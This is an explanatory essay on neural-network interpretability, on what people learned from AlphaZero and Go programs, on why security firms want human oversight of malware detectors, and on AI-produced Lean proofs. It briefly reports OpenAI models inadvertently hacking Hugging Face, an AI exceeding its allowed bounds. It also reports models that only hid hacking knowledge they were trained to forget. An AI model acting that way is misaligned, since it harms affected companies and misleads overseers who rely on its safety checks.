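Interpretability researchers look for summaries of this kind inside trained networks. For years many of them thought individual neurons, the units in certain layers, were the wrong place to look. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called such neurons *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones. To separate these, researchers trained a second model, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to approximate the first using parts that were easier to interpret, and then studied the second model.

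Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and was one of the people who first described the tangled neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He thinks many other neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and gradually extended it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

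Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate *neuron poles*. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron could therefore have two different jobs and still count as two clean poles. The percentages also depend on how weak a response researchers count and on what they regard as one job. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. Even so, the 90% figure is far higher than the result of an OpenAI project he started, which found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

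Other researchers had been moving the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test because random text is seldom close to the right subject. In a harder test, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tigges and colleagues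 accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. This explains a combination that seems arbitrary if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

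Knowing what each neuron does still leaves a lot unexplained. To work out the malware detector's verdict, the reader needed the weights of the five features as well as their names, and had to add the weights up. That is easy with five features but hopeless with hundreds of thousands. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represent something related to the fact.

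In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model has to use. They switched off the weakest neurons at each token until the model's error rose by 2.9%, the same rise that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number that had to stay on rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing how the largest model produces a single token would take about 2.9 million words, roughly the length of thirty novels. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

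So researchers may have described the molecules well without having found temperature and pressure. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) offer one candidate for a larger-scale description in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found a small set of internal representations that a model can report in words and use flexibly in reasoning. Much more processing happens automatically underneath, so an account of the reportable part would leave out most of the model's activity.

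*Media Monitor* also reports three researchers' reactions from before the November studies came out. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team had already announced that it was giving up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and moving to problems where it could measure practical progress.

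Partial understanding is already of some use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the models' neurons helped to show how. Someone who only asked the models questions could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

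### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Describing a network's parts does not necessarily teach a person anything new. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to get people to learn something new from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal PNAS in 2025.

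They began with positions where AlphaZero had considered a good line of play and a worse one. Each line produces a list of numbers inside the network, say *z*⁺ for the good line and *z*⁻ for the worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v*, with most entries at zero, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

in pair after pair. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as in the malware detector. A *v* that satisfies this is a candidate concept, because it picks out something that the good lines have more of.

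The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They judged a concept new if patterns from AlphaZero's games captured it better than patterns from games between top human players.

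Four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the start, with gains of roughly 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

This is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn what a machine discovered by itself, but four people is a very small sample. A gain of 6 points is about one more correct answer in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Because the researchers chose concepts that they had already managed to teach to another network, the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The study also tested only whether the grandmasters could find the right move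 in new positions, not whether they could explain it, which is the other half of understanding.

The history of Go provides a much larger but less controlled sample. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and strong Go programs later became available to anyone. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and compare it with the chance after the program's preferred move.

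Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions. This suggests that players did more than replace one set of memorised openings with another. But comparing decisions before and after the programs arrived can't show what caused the improvement. And because a program rated the moves, players who copied programs would score well whether or not they knew why the moves were good.

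### When the route to an idea doesn't matter

In many cases, nobody needs to look inside the machine. Duede relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, where people come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, where they show that the ideas are right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody has to explain the dream before testing the idea. Duede argues that a network's opacity is likewise harmless when scientists use the network only to find ideas and then justify them by other means.

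His main example is about mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric measurements might be connected to its *signature*, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, and the network was right about 78% of the time, so there was probably a connection to find. Next they measured how sensitive the network's error was to each measurement, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the knot's *slope*, and conjectured a formula. They then found knots that broke the formula, and revised it into a theorem that they could prove for every knot *K* of a large class called hyperbolic knots:

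|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, *c* is a fixed number, and vol and inj are two geometric measurements, the volume and the injectivity radius. In words, the slope is close to twice the signature, and the geometry limits how far apart they can be. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so a reader who has never heard of machine learning can check and understand it.

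One could object that finding the three important measurements already involved interpreting the network. Duede replies that the method looked only at the inputs, whose meaning everyone knew, and that the mathematicians could have found the same three by trying different combinations.

The aftershock network is another example. Geophysicists can use earthquake records to test a theory based on stress in the rock, regardless of how the network worked.

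The argument depends on people having some other way to justify the idea. If the only known justification were a proof too long for anyone to read, people could adopt the idea but would not know why it was true. Tao points out that nobody has found a conceptually elegant proof of the four colour theorem, and perhaps nobody ever will.

Duede also limits his claim to cases where the network's output is a step toward a finding. When the output is the finding, as in a medical diagnosis, he thinks opacity is a serious problem, because the reasons for the answer are inside the network. A malware detector belongs in this group because its output is a verdict on one file, not a theory of malicious software that someone can take time to test. The verdict often comes within a fraction of a second, and somebody has to decide whether to act on it.

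## Why security firms say people must keep training and controlling the systems

Several large security firms want a person to make that decision, at least when the verdict is unclear or the action would be drastic. They also want people to label the files a detector learns from and to correct its mistakes.

### What the firms say

*The Machines Are Coming! The Machines Are Coming!* (2016) makes the boldest version of the claim, and one of the oldest. In it, Steve Grobman, then chief technology officer of Intel Security, wrote that machines cannot replicate human judgment and experience. By 2017 he was at McAfee, promoting "human-machine teaming". According to Nextgov's *It Will Take Human-Machine Teams to Fight Cyber Threats, McAfee CTO Says* (2017), he thought machine learning could help US government agencies stop attacks, but only with people involved.

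Michal Salat, threat intelligence director at the antivirus firm Avast, told Ziegler (2017) in *DEF CON Interview* that "human threat analysts are needed to train the machines". He added that people were still better at some of the work, such as seeing a threat in its social and geopolitical context.

ESET, another antivirus firm, described its practice in *Is Machine Learning Cybersecurity's Silver Bullet?*, a white paper from around 2017. Experienced staff evaluate the samples that differ too much from the rest for the model to label reliably. In May 2026, ESET said it was aiming for "highly automated, supervised" protection rather than simply replacing analysts with AI agents.

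Kaspersky has written the most on the subject. Its *How AI and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity are Shaping the Future*, which cites data from 2024, says that human teams "will still be essential" because neither machine learning nor AI is capable of critical thinking or creativity. Its 2025 paper on the partnership between people and AI says that an expert "will always have the final say". Kaspersky's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* says that nearly every aspect of security AI will need human guidance until machines can do most tasks by themselves.

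The word "always" doesn't fit the products that Kaspersky describes in the same 2025 paper. One automatically filters out alerts it classifies as false, so no analyst has a say on those. Others respond to threats with fully automated chains of action. People keep the final say over the alerts they receive and over the rules that determine which alerts reach them.

Kaspersky's *Will AI replace SOC analysts?* gives a more modest and more believable account of how people control AI in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Staff check a sample of the AI's verdicts and retrain it if the error rate exceeds a set limit, such as 2%. At that limit, an AI that closed 10,000 alerts a month could make up to 200 mistakes before anyone had to retrain it. Staff also keep some critical alerts away from the AI.

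Together, the firms give six reasons for keeping people involved: the need for labeled data, errors that compound, false alarms, adversaries who adapt, business context and legal responsibility.

### Labels, and errors that feed on themselves

First, a supervised detector needs labelled files. ESET sorts its samples into malicious, clean and potentially unwanted, and says it has spent almost three decades collecting them. Without labels, an algorithm can still group similar files, but it can't identify which group is dangerous.

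Endgame, a security firm that joined Elastic in 2019, explains in *You Gotta Tame The Beast Before You Let It Out Of Its Cage* why labelling files correctly is harder than collecting them. Files often arrive from its sensors with no label, and an expert may have to take a program apart to find out what it does, which costs too much to repeat for millions of files. Malware that nobody has recognised yet usually ends up among the clean samples. Some files have no clear label, such as tools that administrators use to control computers remotely and that intruders also use once they have broken in. Whether such a tool counts as malware is partly a matter of policy, so more skill at analysing files won't settle it.

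People also have to choose a representative collection of training samples. Endgame imagines a training set in which every malicious sample changes the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings, and no clean sample does. The model would learn to flag anything that touches the registry. ESET's chief technology officer, Juraj Malcho, likewise said in Infosecurity Magazine's *ESET CTO* that training a model on an unbalanced set produces junk because the input is junk.

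Trend Micro's *Machine Learning* offers a little experimental support for this view. In 2017 the firm tested an early *end-to-end* model, which learns what to measure in a file. It detected unknown threats less accurately than systems that relied on experts' choices. But the result is nine years old and concerns only one model, so it is weak evidence of what machine learning now needs from people, which a later section discusses.

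The second reason is that a system that learns from its own verdicts can reinforce its mistakes. For example, the small malware detector from the first section gave a harmless game launcher a total of 0.2 and wrongly flagged it. When a person supplied the correct label, −1, one training step lowered the total to −0.4.

If instead nobody checks the detector's verdict of +1, that verdict becomes the label. The difference between total and label is then 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the same formula adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.08 to each weight that applies and to the fixed amount. The launcher's total rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which strengthens the wrong verdict.

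The mistake also spreads. Take another harmless program that is packed, signed and writes into other programs' memory, but doesn't start itself:

before: 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.2 (passes)

after: 0.68 − 1.12 + 0.98 − 0.42 = 0.12 (flagged)

If its verdict becomes a label too, the next step will push the weights further the same way.

In an April 2017 post on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, ESET warned that even one incorrect input could snowball until the whole product failed. That could happen to a detector with five weights, but one wrong label among millions will usually make little difference. Kaspersky also deliberately trains small models on the verdicts of larger ones. The larger models run in a laboratory, where they can use detailed records of what a file does when it runs, so their verdicts contain information that the small models don't have. The danger comes from training in a closed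 loop, where no new information enters. A person can break the loop, but so can any other independent source of answers.

### Two million false alarms

Endgame also shows how a detector with an excellent score can be useless in practice. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose it is 0.001, or one in a thousand. A Windows 7 computer holds about 50,000 programs, and a large organisation might have 40,000 computers:

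0.001 × 50,000 × 40,000 = 2,000,000 false alarms

If a malware detector raised two million false alarms on a network, an analyst who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 17 years to review them. If the network also held 1,000 malicious files and the detector caught every one, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

Endgame's figure assumes that nobody makes corrections along the way. Computers in the same organisation share most of their programs, so one correction can clear the same alarm on many machines. If 49,500 of the 50,000 programs were the same on every machine, about 50 files would cause 1.98 million of the alarms. At the same rate of one minute per file, an analyst could clear those 50 files in under an hour, leaving about 20,000 alarms.

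The calculation supports having an analyst, but not having the analyst check every alarm. The false alarm rate would have to be one in ten million for this network to produce only 200 false alarms, and no amount of human attention can make up for a higher rate.

False alarms can also do direct harm. ESET gives the example of a car factory that stops production because its security software deleted part of the program that runs the line. ESET thinks an error like that could cost more than an infection.

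Two settings in ESET's product show what a person adds. Six algorithms classify each file. On the aggressive setting, the product flags a file if most of them classify it as malicious. On the conservative setting, a single "clean" result lets the file through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each algorithm catches 95% of malware, wrongly flags 1% of clean files, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. The last column uses the two billion programs on Endgame's network.

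| Rule | Malware caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of six say "malicious" | 99.8% | About 300 |
| All six say "malicious" | 73.5% | Almost none |

Algorithms trained on the same samples tend to make the same mistakes, so real results would be worse. But the pattern explains why ESET recommends the aggressive setting for organisations with a competent administrator to judge what the product flags, and the conservative setting for those with less expert oversight. An organisation can use a more sensitive detector if it has someone to sort the alarms.

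### An opponent who changes the game

Grobman's best-known argument compares security with weather forecasting. Better forecasting doesn't change how water evaporates, he said in ITPro's *Why being human still matters in the world of cyber security*, but criminals respond when detectors improve. Machine learning has helped to cut the error in hurricane forecasts from 350 miles to 100, according to McAfee's *Why Human-Machine Teaming Will Lead to Better Security Outcomes*, and the better forecasts have not affected the paths hurricanes take.

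ESET says attackers can hide malicious code in the pixels of a picture, or split it between several files that are harmless until combined. In a post about its "HuMachine" approach, Kaspersky says that a creative person who can see how a model works, or who has enough time to experiment, will always get past it. Kaspersky concludes that "a human must supervise the robot".

In *Security Orchestration and Incident Response*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that automation is fixed, while the people responding to an attack are never certain what is going on and face an opponent who adapts. He says they need a system that people control and can change as they go.

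All of this shows that a defence has to keep changing, but not that a person has to make the changes. To argue that a person must, Grobman adds that people understand human intellect better than machines do, and McAfee says that people will remain critical as long as the adversaries are human.

That condition is less secure than it was in 2017. Sophos (2026) reports that one group of attackers used AI agents to test ways around security software faster than a human developer could, though it found little evidence of entirely new types of attack. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *ESET* reported that Tony Anscombe, an ESET expert, thought AI was not yet attacking anyone by itself. The following month, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No criminal was behind this accident, so an analyst's skill at working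 out how criminals think would not have applied.

Kaspersky says some attacks now take as little as half an hour, so a defence that waits for a person may respond too late.

ESET said in a 2017 post that fighting an opponent with general intelligence would require an equally general AI, and that the machine learning of the time was too narrow. If machines become general enough, that reason for relying on people will no longer hold.

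The firm also used a mathematical argument against competitors who claimed to judge every file correctly before it ran. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then behaves well if the verdict is "malicious" and badly if it is "clean". The detector would be wrong either way, so it can't be perfect. The computer scientist Fred Cohen used similar reasoning about viruses in the 1980s. The argument refutes claims of 100% detection, but it doesn't support human supervision in particular, because the program could also do the opposite of whatever an analyst predicted.

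### Context and responsibility

Judging some alerts requires facts that aren't in the file or the network traffic. Suppose a program copies a customer database to an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. It might be theft or a move to new equipment that the IT department planned weeks ago, and the traffic could look the same either way. Kaspersky's 2025 paper makes this point about one-off tasks.

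Part of this advantage is just access to information. If the move is in the IT department's calendar and the software can read the calendar, it can dismiss the alert too. People keep the advantage when nobody has written the fact down. They also have a separate role in deciding whether to allow an exception, because someone needs the authority to approve it.

Kaspersky's legal argument is that human control makes breaches of policy and law less likely, but the company gives no figures to support it. An analyst who approves a hundred actions an hour might prevent very few violations. A later section covers how well people review the actions that machines propose.

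A better argument, which doesn't rely on that prediction, is that a person has to be accountable for what the software does. If security software cuts a hospital off from its patient records, somebody has to explain why and fix it, and nobody can sue or dismiss the software. McAfee comes close to this argument when it says some responses have severe consequences for a network, and a person should judge whether they suit the level of risk.

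Even so, someone can be answerable for a system without approving each action, just as a company that runs lifts is responsible for them although nobody approves every journey. The legal reason supports giving a named person or organisation the power to set the rules and switch the system off. Requiring a person to approve individual actions needs a further justification, such as that their effects are severe or hard to reverse.

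### Three meanings of "needed"

When a firm says that a system needs people, it may mean that the system will work badly without them, or that it will be unsafe, because even a detector that is right nearly all the time can do great harm when it is wrong. It may also mean that someone must be answerable for what the system does.

| Reason | What people supply | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Correct answers to learn from | Working well |
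| Errors that feed on themselves | A check from outside the system | Working well and safety |
| False alarms | Sorting, and a brake on costly actions | Working well and safety |
| Adaptive adversary | Ideas about attacks not yet seen | Working well and safety |
| Business context | Missing facts, and permission for exceptions | Working well, safety and answerability |
| Legal responsibility | Someone to give reasons and bear the consequences | Answerability |

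Different evidence is relevant to each meaning. If a system worked just as well after its operators stopped labelling files by hand, people would no longer be needed for it to work well. People are needed for safety if they and the machine together make fewer serious errors than the machine alone, which may or may not be true. Neither result would settle who should answer for the system, because even a perfect detector would act on somebody's behalf.

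The firms seldom separate these meanings, which makes their case look both stronger and easier to refute than it is. Kaspersky's 2025 paper cites wrongful alerts, business context and legal duties within a few sentences, as if they all supported the same "final say". A reader who sees that machines now label files well might wrongly conclude that the whole case fails.

### Whether machines can be creative

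In the same paper, Kaspersky doubts that a SOC can be fully automated, because machines would have to take abstract concepts from one situation and reframe them in another. It says only people have that kind of creativity and critical thought. Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion and an ambassador for Avast, argued more broadly in the interview with Ziegler that machines can't be creative because they have no passion and don't dream.

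In 2026 there was a good deal of evidence that machines come up with useful ideas that experts had missed, and this matters for security whether or not machines dream.

In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif had found the first in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A team at Google-owned Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI.

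Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the flaws had come up in a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers knew of no way for an attacker to use it to run code, couldn't agree on a fix, and let the work stall. The AI-assisted reports of August 2026 showed how serious it was.

But the machines succeeded only with human help. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) reports that others had already audited PHP extensively with AI assistance. Calif succeeded within days, after asking questions based on research that Stefan Esser, a PHP security specialist, had published in 2004. The firm thinks that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. This is good evidence for having people and machines work together, as the security firms recommend, but not for replacing security researchers with machines.

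A case from July suggests that the model sometimes does more of the inventing. A researcher at Searchlight Cyber described an attack on WordPress, the website software, that an OpenAI model worked out in four hours. They called part of it "completely absurd" and said it took "much, much longer to understand".

Cryptography is a harder test, because specialists spend years trying to break a method before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports two new attacks that researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

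In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptography now used to protect the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there from the start. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptographic methods by mid-2027. They are withholding how they found the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how much the researchers guided the models.

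Kaspersky's premise is therefore false as a general statement about AI. It may still be true of many products that security firms sell, since a small classifier on a laptop doesn't reframe abstract concepts. Models that succeed at finding flaws also may not do as well in a security operations center. An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives a model a clear goal, whereas an analyst who dismisses an odd login may never learn whether that was right.

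### Which reasons survive

The argument from legal responsibility holds even if models become more capable, because it doesn't depend on machines' limitations. The argument from business context still applies wherever the facts are unwritten or somebody has to permit an exception. The false-alarm calculation also holds, since it depends only on error rates and numbers of files, though a more capable model could do more of the sorting.

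The arguments about labels and self-feeding errors hold in a weaker form. A detector still needs some source of answers other than its own verdicts, but that source could be an analyst, a second model, or a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where a suspicious program can run without doing damage.

The firms' argument that people are needed because attackers keep adapting has weakened the most. The firms relied on people to foresee attacks that nobody had seen before, and models can now do some of that. Defenses need to keep adapting as much as ever, but it is now less clear that people must do this work.

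The new discoveries also create checking work for people, which isn't among the six reasons. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is subtler. A computer-checked proof can help, but as in mathematics, an expert often has to check the formal statement. Software has a similar bottleneck. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme that paid for Calif's audit, security engineers review the AI's findings before passing them to the software's maintainers. This work grows as machines report more flaws, at least until machines can do the checking reliably too.

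### Who profits from each answer

None of these firms is neutral. Sophos sells managed detection and response, a service in which its analysts watch customers' systems. Its *Human-in-the-loop security will define 2026* predicts that human-guided security will determine which organisations stay resilient. In *Generative AI and cybersecurity*, it warns that rivals will sell software as if it were such a service, with AI making up for a shortage of human experts. Both predictions may be right, but they would also help Sophos sell its analysts' time.

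ESET also had a commercial interest in its argument about labels. It had spent almost thirty years collecting samples, and it asked where a new company could get enough. It called competitors who relied on machine learning alone "post-truth" vendors. The same white paper contains evidence for those competitors. A month-old version of ESET's model correctly labelled samples of two new malware families, WannaCryptor and CoinMiner, as malicious, although it could not have been trained on either.

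The companies that sell AI have the opposite interest. OpenAI presented the PHP discovery as proof that AI can catch flaws across the internet before criminals do, while Calif, which sells its researchers' skills, stressed how much they had contributed. Customers' habits also influence what security firms say. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, part of a 2026 survey, about 60% of security staff said that AI in their security operations center could act only with human approval, so a firm that promises human control is offering what most of them already have.

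A firm's statements are most useful when it has no commercial reason to make them. Kaspersky sells the services of its experts, yet its 2025 paper advertises AI as a way to hire fewer people. Vectra sells automated detection and, as KPMG's *AI and the new rules of cybersecurity* (2026) reports, no longer expands its monitoring service by adding analysts. It still keeps human specialists for "context, oversight and engineering", but not for sorting alerts. Despite their different products, the two firms describe much the same future, in which security teams still need people, but fewer of them.

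## Whether people understand what machines now prove in mathematics

When a security analyst can't explain a detector's verdict, the verdict may also be wrong, and the two problems are hard to separate. They are easier to separate in mathematics, because software can verify a machine's proof whether or not anyone understands it.

In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Jun-Yong Park illustrates the difference between checking an answer and understanding it with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Anyone can add them one at a time and get 5,050, and a second person can check the answer by adding them again, but neither learns why the total is 5,050. If the numbers are written in a row, and then backwards in a second row underneath, each of the hundred columns adds up to 101. The two rows therefore total 10,100, and one row is half of that. Someone who sees this can also quickly work out the sum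 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

### What Lean checks

Most of the recent machine proofs come with a version in Lean, the best-known proof assistant. Its small core program, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. Lean rejects the whole proof if even one step among millions is wrong.

In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI has written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

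- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. One tool checks that nobody has changed a key definition in a way that makes the theorem trivially true. Running the proof through several kernels written by different people makes it unlikely that a bug in one let a false step through.

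A person has to answer the first question, whether the formal statement says what was intended, and can make an honest mistake. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so by convention Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. It will therefore accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*. Anyone who had ordinary subtraction in mind, where the answer is −1, would have a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they intended. The risk is smaller for famous problems, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, often contains a statement of the problem that people agreed on beforehand.

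Even when all four answers are good, Lean gives no reason why the theorem is true.

### A proof of 166 pages

A famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Some 10,000 software agents produced the proof in 88 hours, according to Alexander Gamburd's essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. The proof is 166 pages long and comes with 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote the essay later that month, nobody had publicly said they had read the proof in full.

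People understood much of the approach because it came from them. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing, by hand, flows that break down for the simpler equations of an ideal fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge extended their programme in August with help from machines. Tao says Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him in a half-hour telephone call. According to Gamburd, OpenAI's agents assembled their strategy from this human programme, but on a scale no author could have supervised.

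Reading the 166 pages may not reveal how the Lean proof works, either. Torres reports that in October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, since Lean checked the code, but a mathematician who understood the paper would have learned a different argument from the one Lean certified.

By 20 November there was also a proposed proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Tao judged it readable but incomplete. So people may come to understand from a later, better proof why fluids break down, even if no one ever studies the first one closely.

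### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers. A refined version of Gauss's formula estimates that there are about 78,630 primes below a million, which is about 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one is counting up to. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. He proposed that all the points where this function equals zero lie on one vertical line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood.

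On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and an independent kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

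None of this explained why primes behave as Riemann expected. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that week, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Mathematicians began working on an explanation immediately. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and traces that inequality back to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in three steps:

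1. Tools from modern number theory put a ceiling on certain weighted sums over primes. The ceiling is only slightly above the square root of *x*, and it holds throughout long stretches of numbers, such as ten thousand to a million, that begin as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there is none.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left.

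Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. The first step is the hard one, and it uses, among other things, chains of about √*x* operations called theta lifts. People can therefore say what must be true for the hypothesis to follow, but they are only beginning to work out why it is true.

The number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof at Cambridge on 1 December, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians came. A talk can convey the plan of a proof without settling its hardest step, but this one shows that experts could explain at least part of it after eleven days.

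### Why line counts mislead

The table shows how long one person would take to read each of these archives at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year.

| Lean archive | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 616,000 | About 10 months |
| Riemann, original | 17 million | About 24 years |
| Riemann, shortened, readable edition | 300,000 | About 5 months |
| Riemann, shortened, compact edition | 76,000 | About 5 weeks |

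The last two rows are the best evidence that line counts overstate how hard a proof is. On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, made with Claude. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted this compact edition, which has less than a two-hundredth of the original's lines. The ideas behind the Riemann hypothesis can't have become that much easier in five days, so most of the missing lines must have been repetition, detours or routine detail.

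Alpöge's announcement put the written version of the proof at more than 250,000 pages. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later admitted that this figure was a joke and that he had deliberately made the document as long as he could. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, though. The edition Sernau's group intended for human readers is four times as long as the compact one.

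People also write very long proofs. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, says in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the complete proof runs to well over 2,000 pages. People wrote it piece by piece, so at every stage somebody knew what that piece was for. Nobody wrote the 17 million lines that way, so readers have to work out the purpose of each part afterwards.

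### The four-colour theorem by comparison

Mathematicians had a similar argument in the 1970s over Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Wolfgang Haken told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the full proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

Few people did, because they already understood the strategy. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. They also showed, for every arrangement on the list, that anyone who could colour a slightly smaller map with four colours could colour this one too. Every smaller map can be coloured with four, since this is the smallest that can't, so this one can be as well. That contradiction means no map needs five colours. The computer went through the list.

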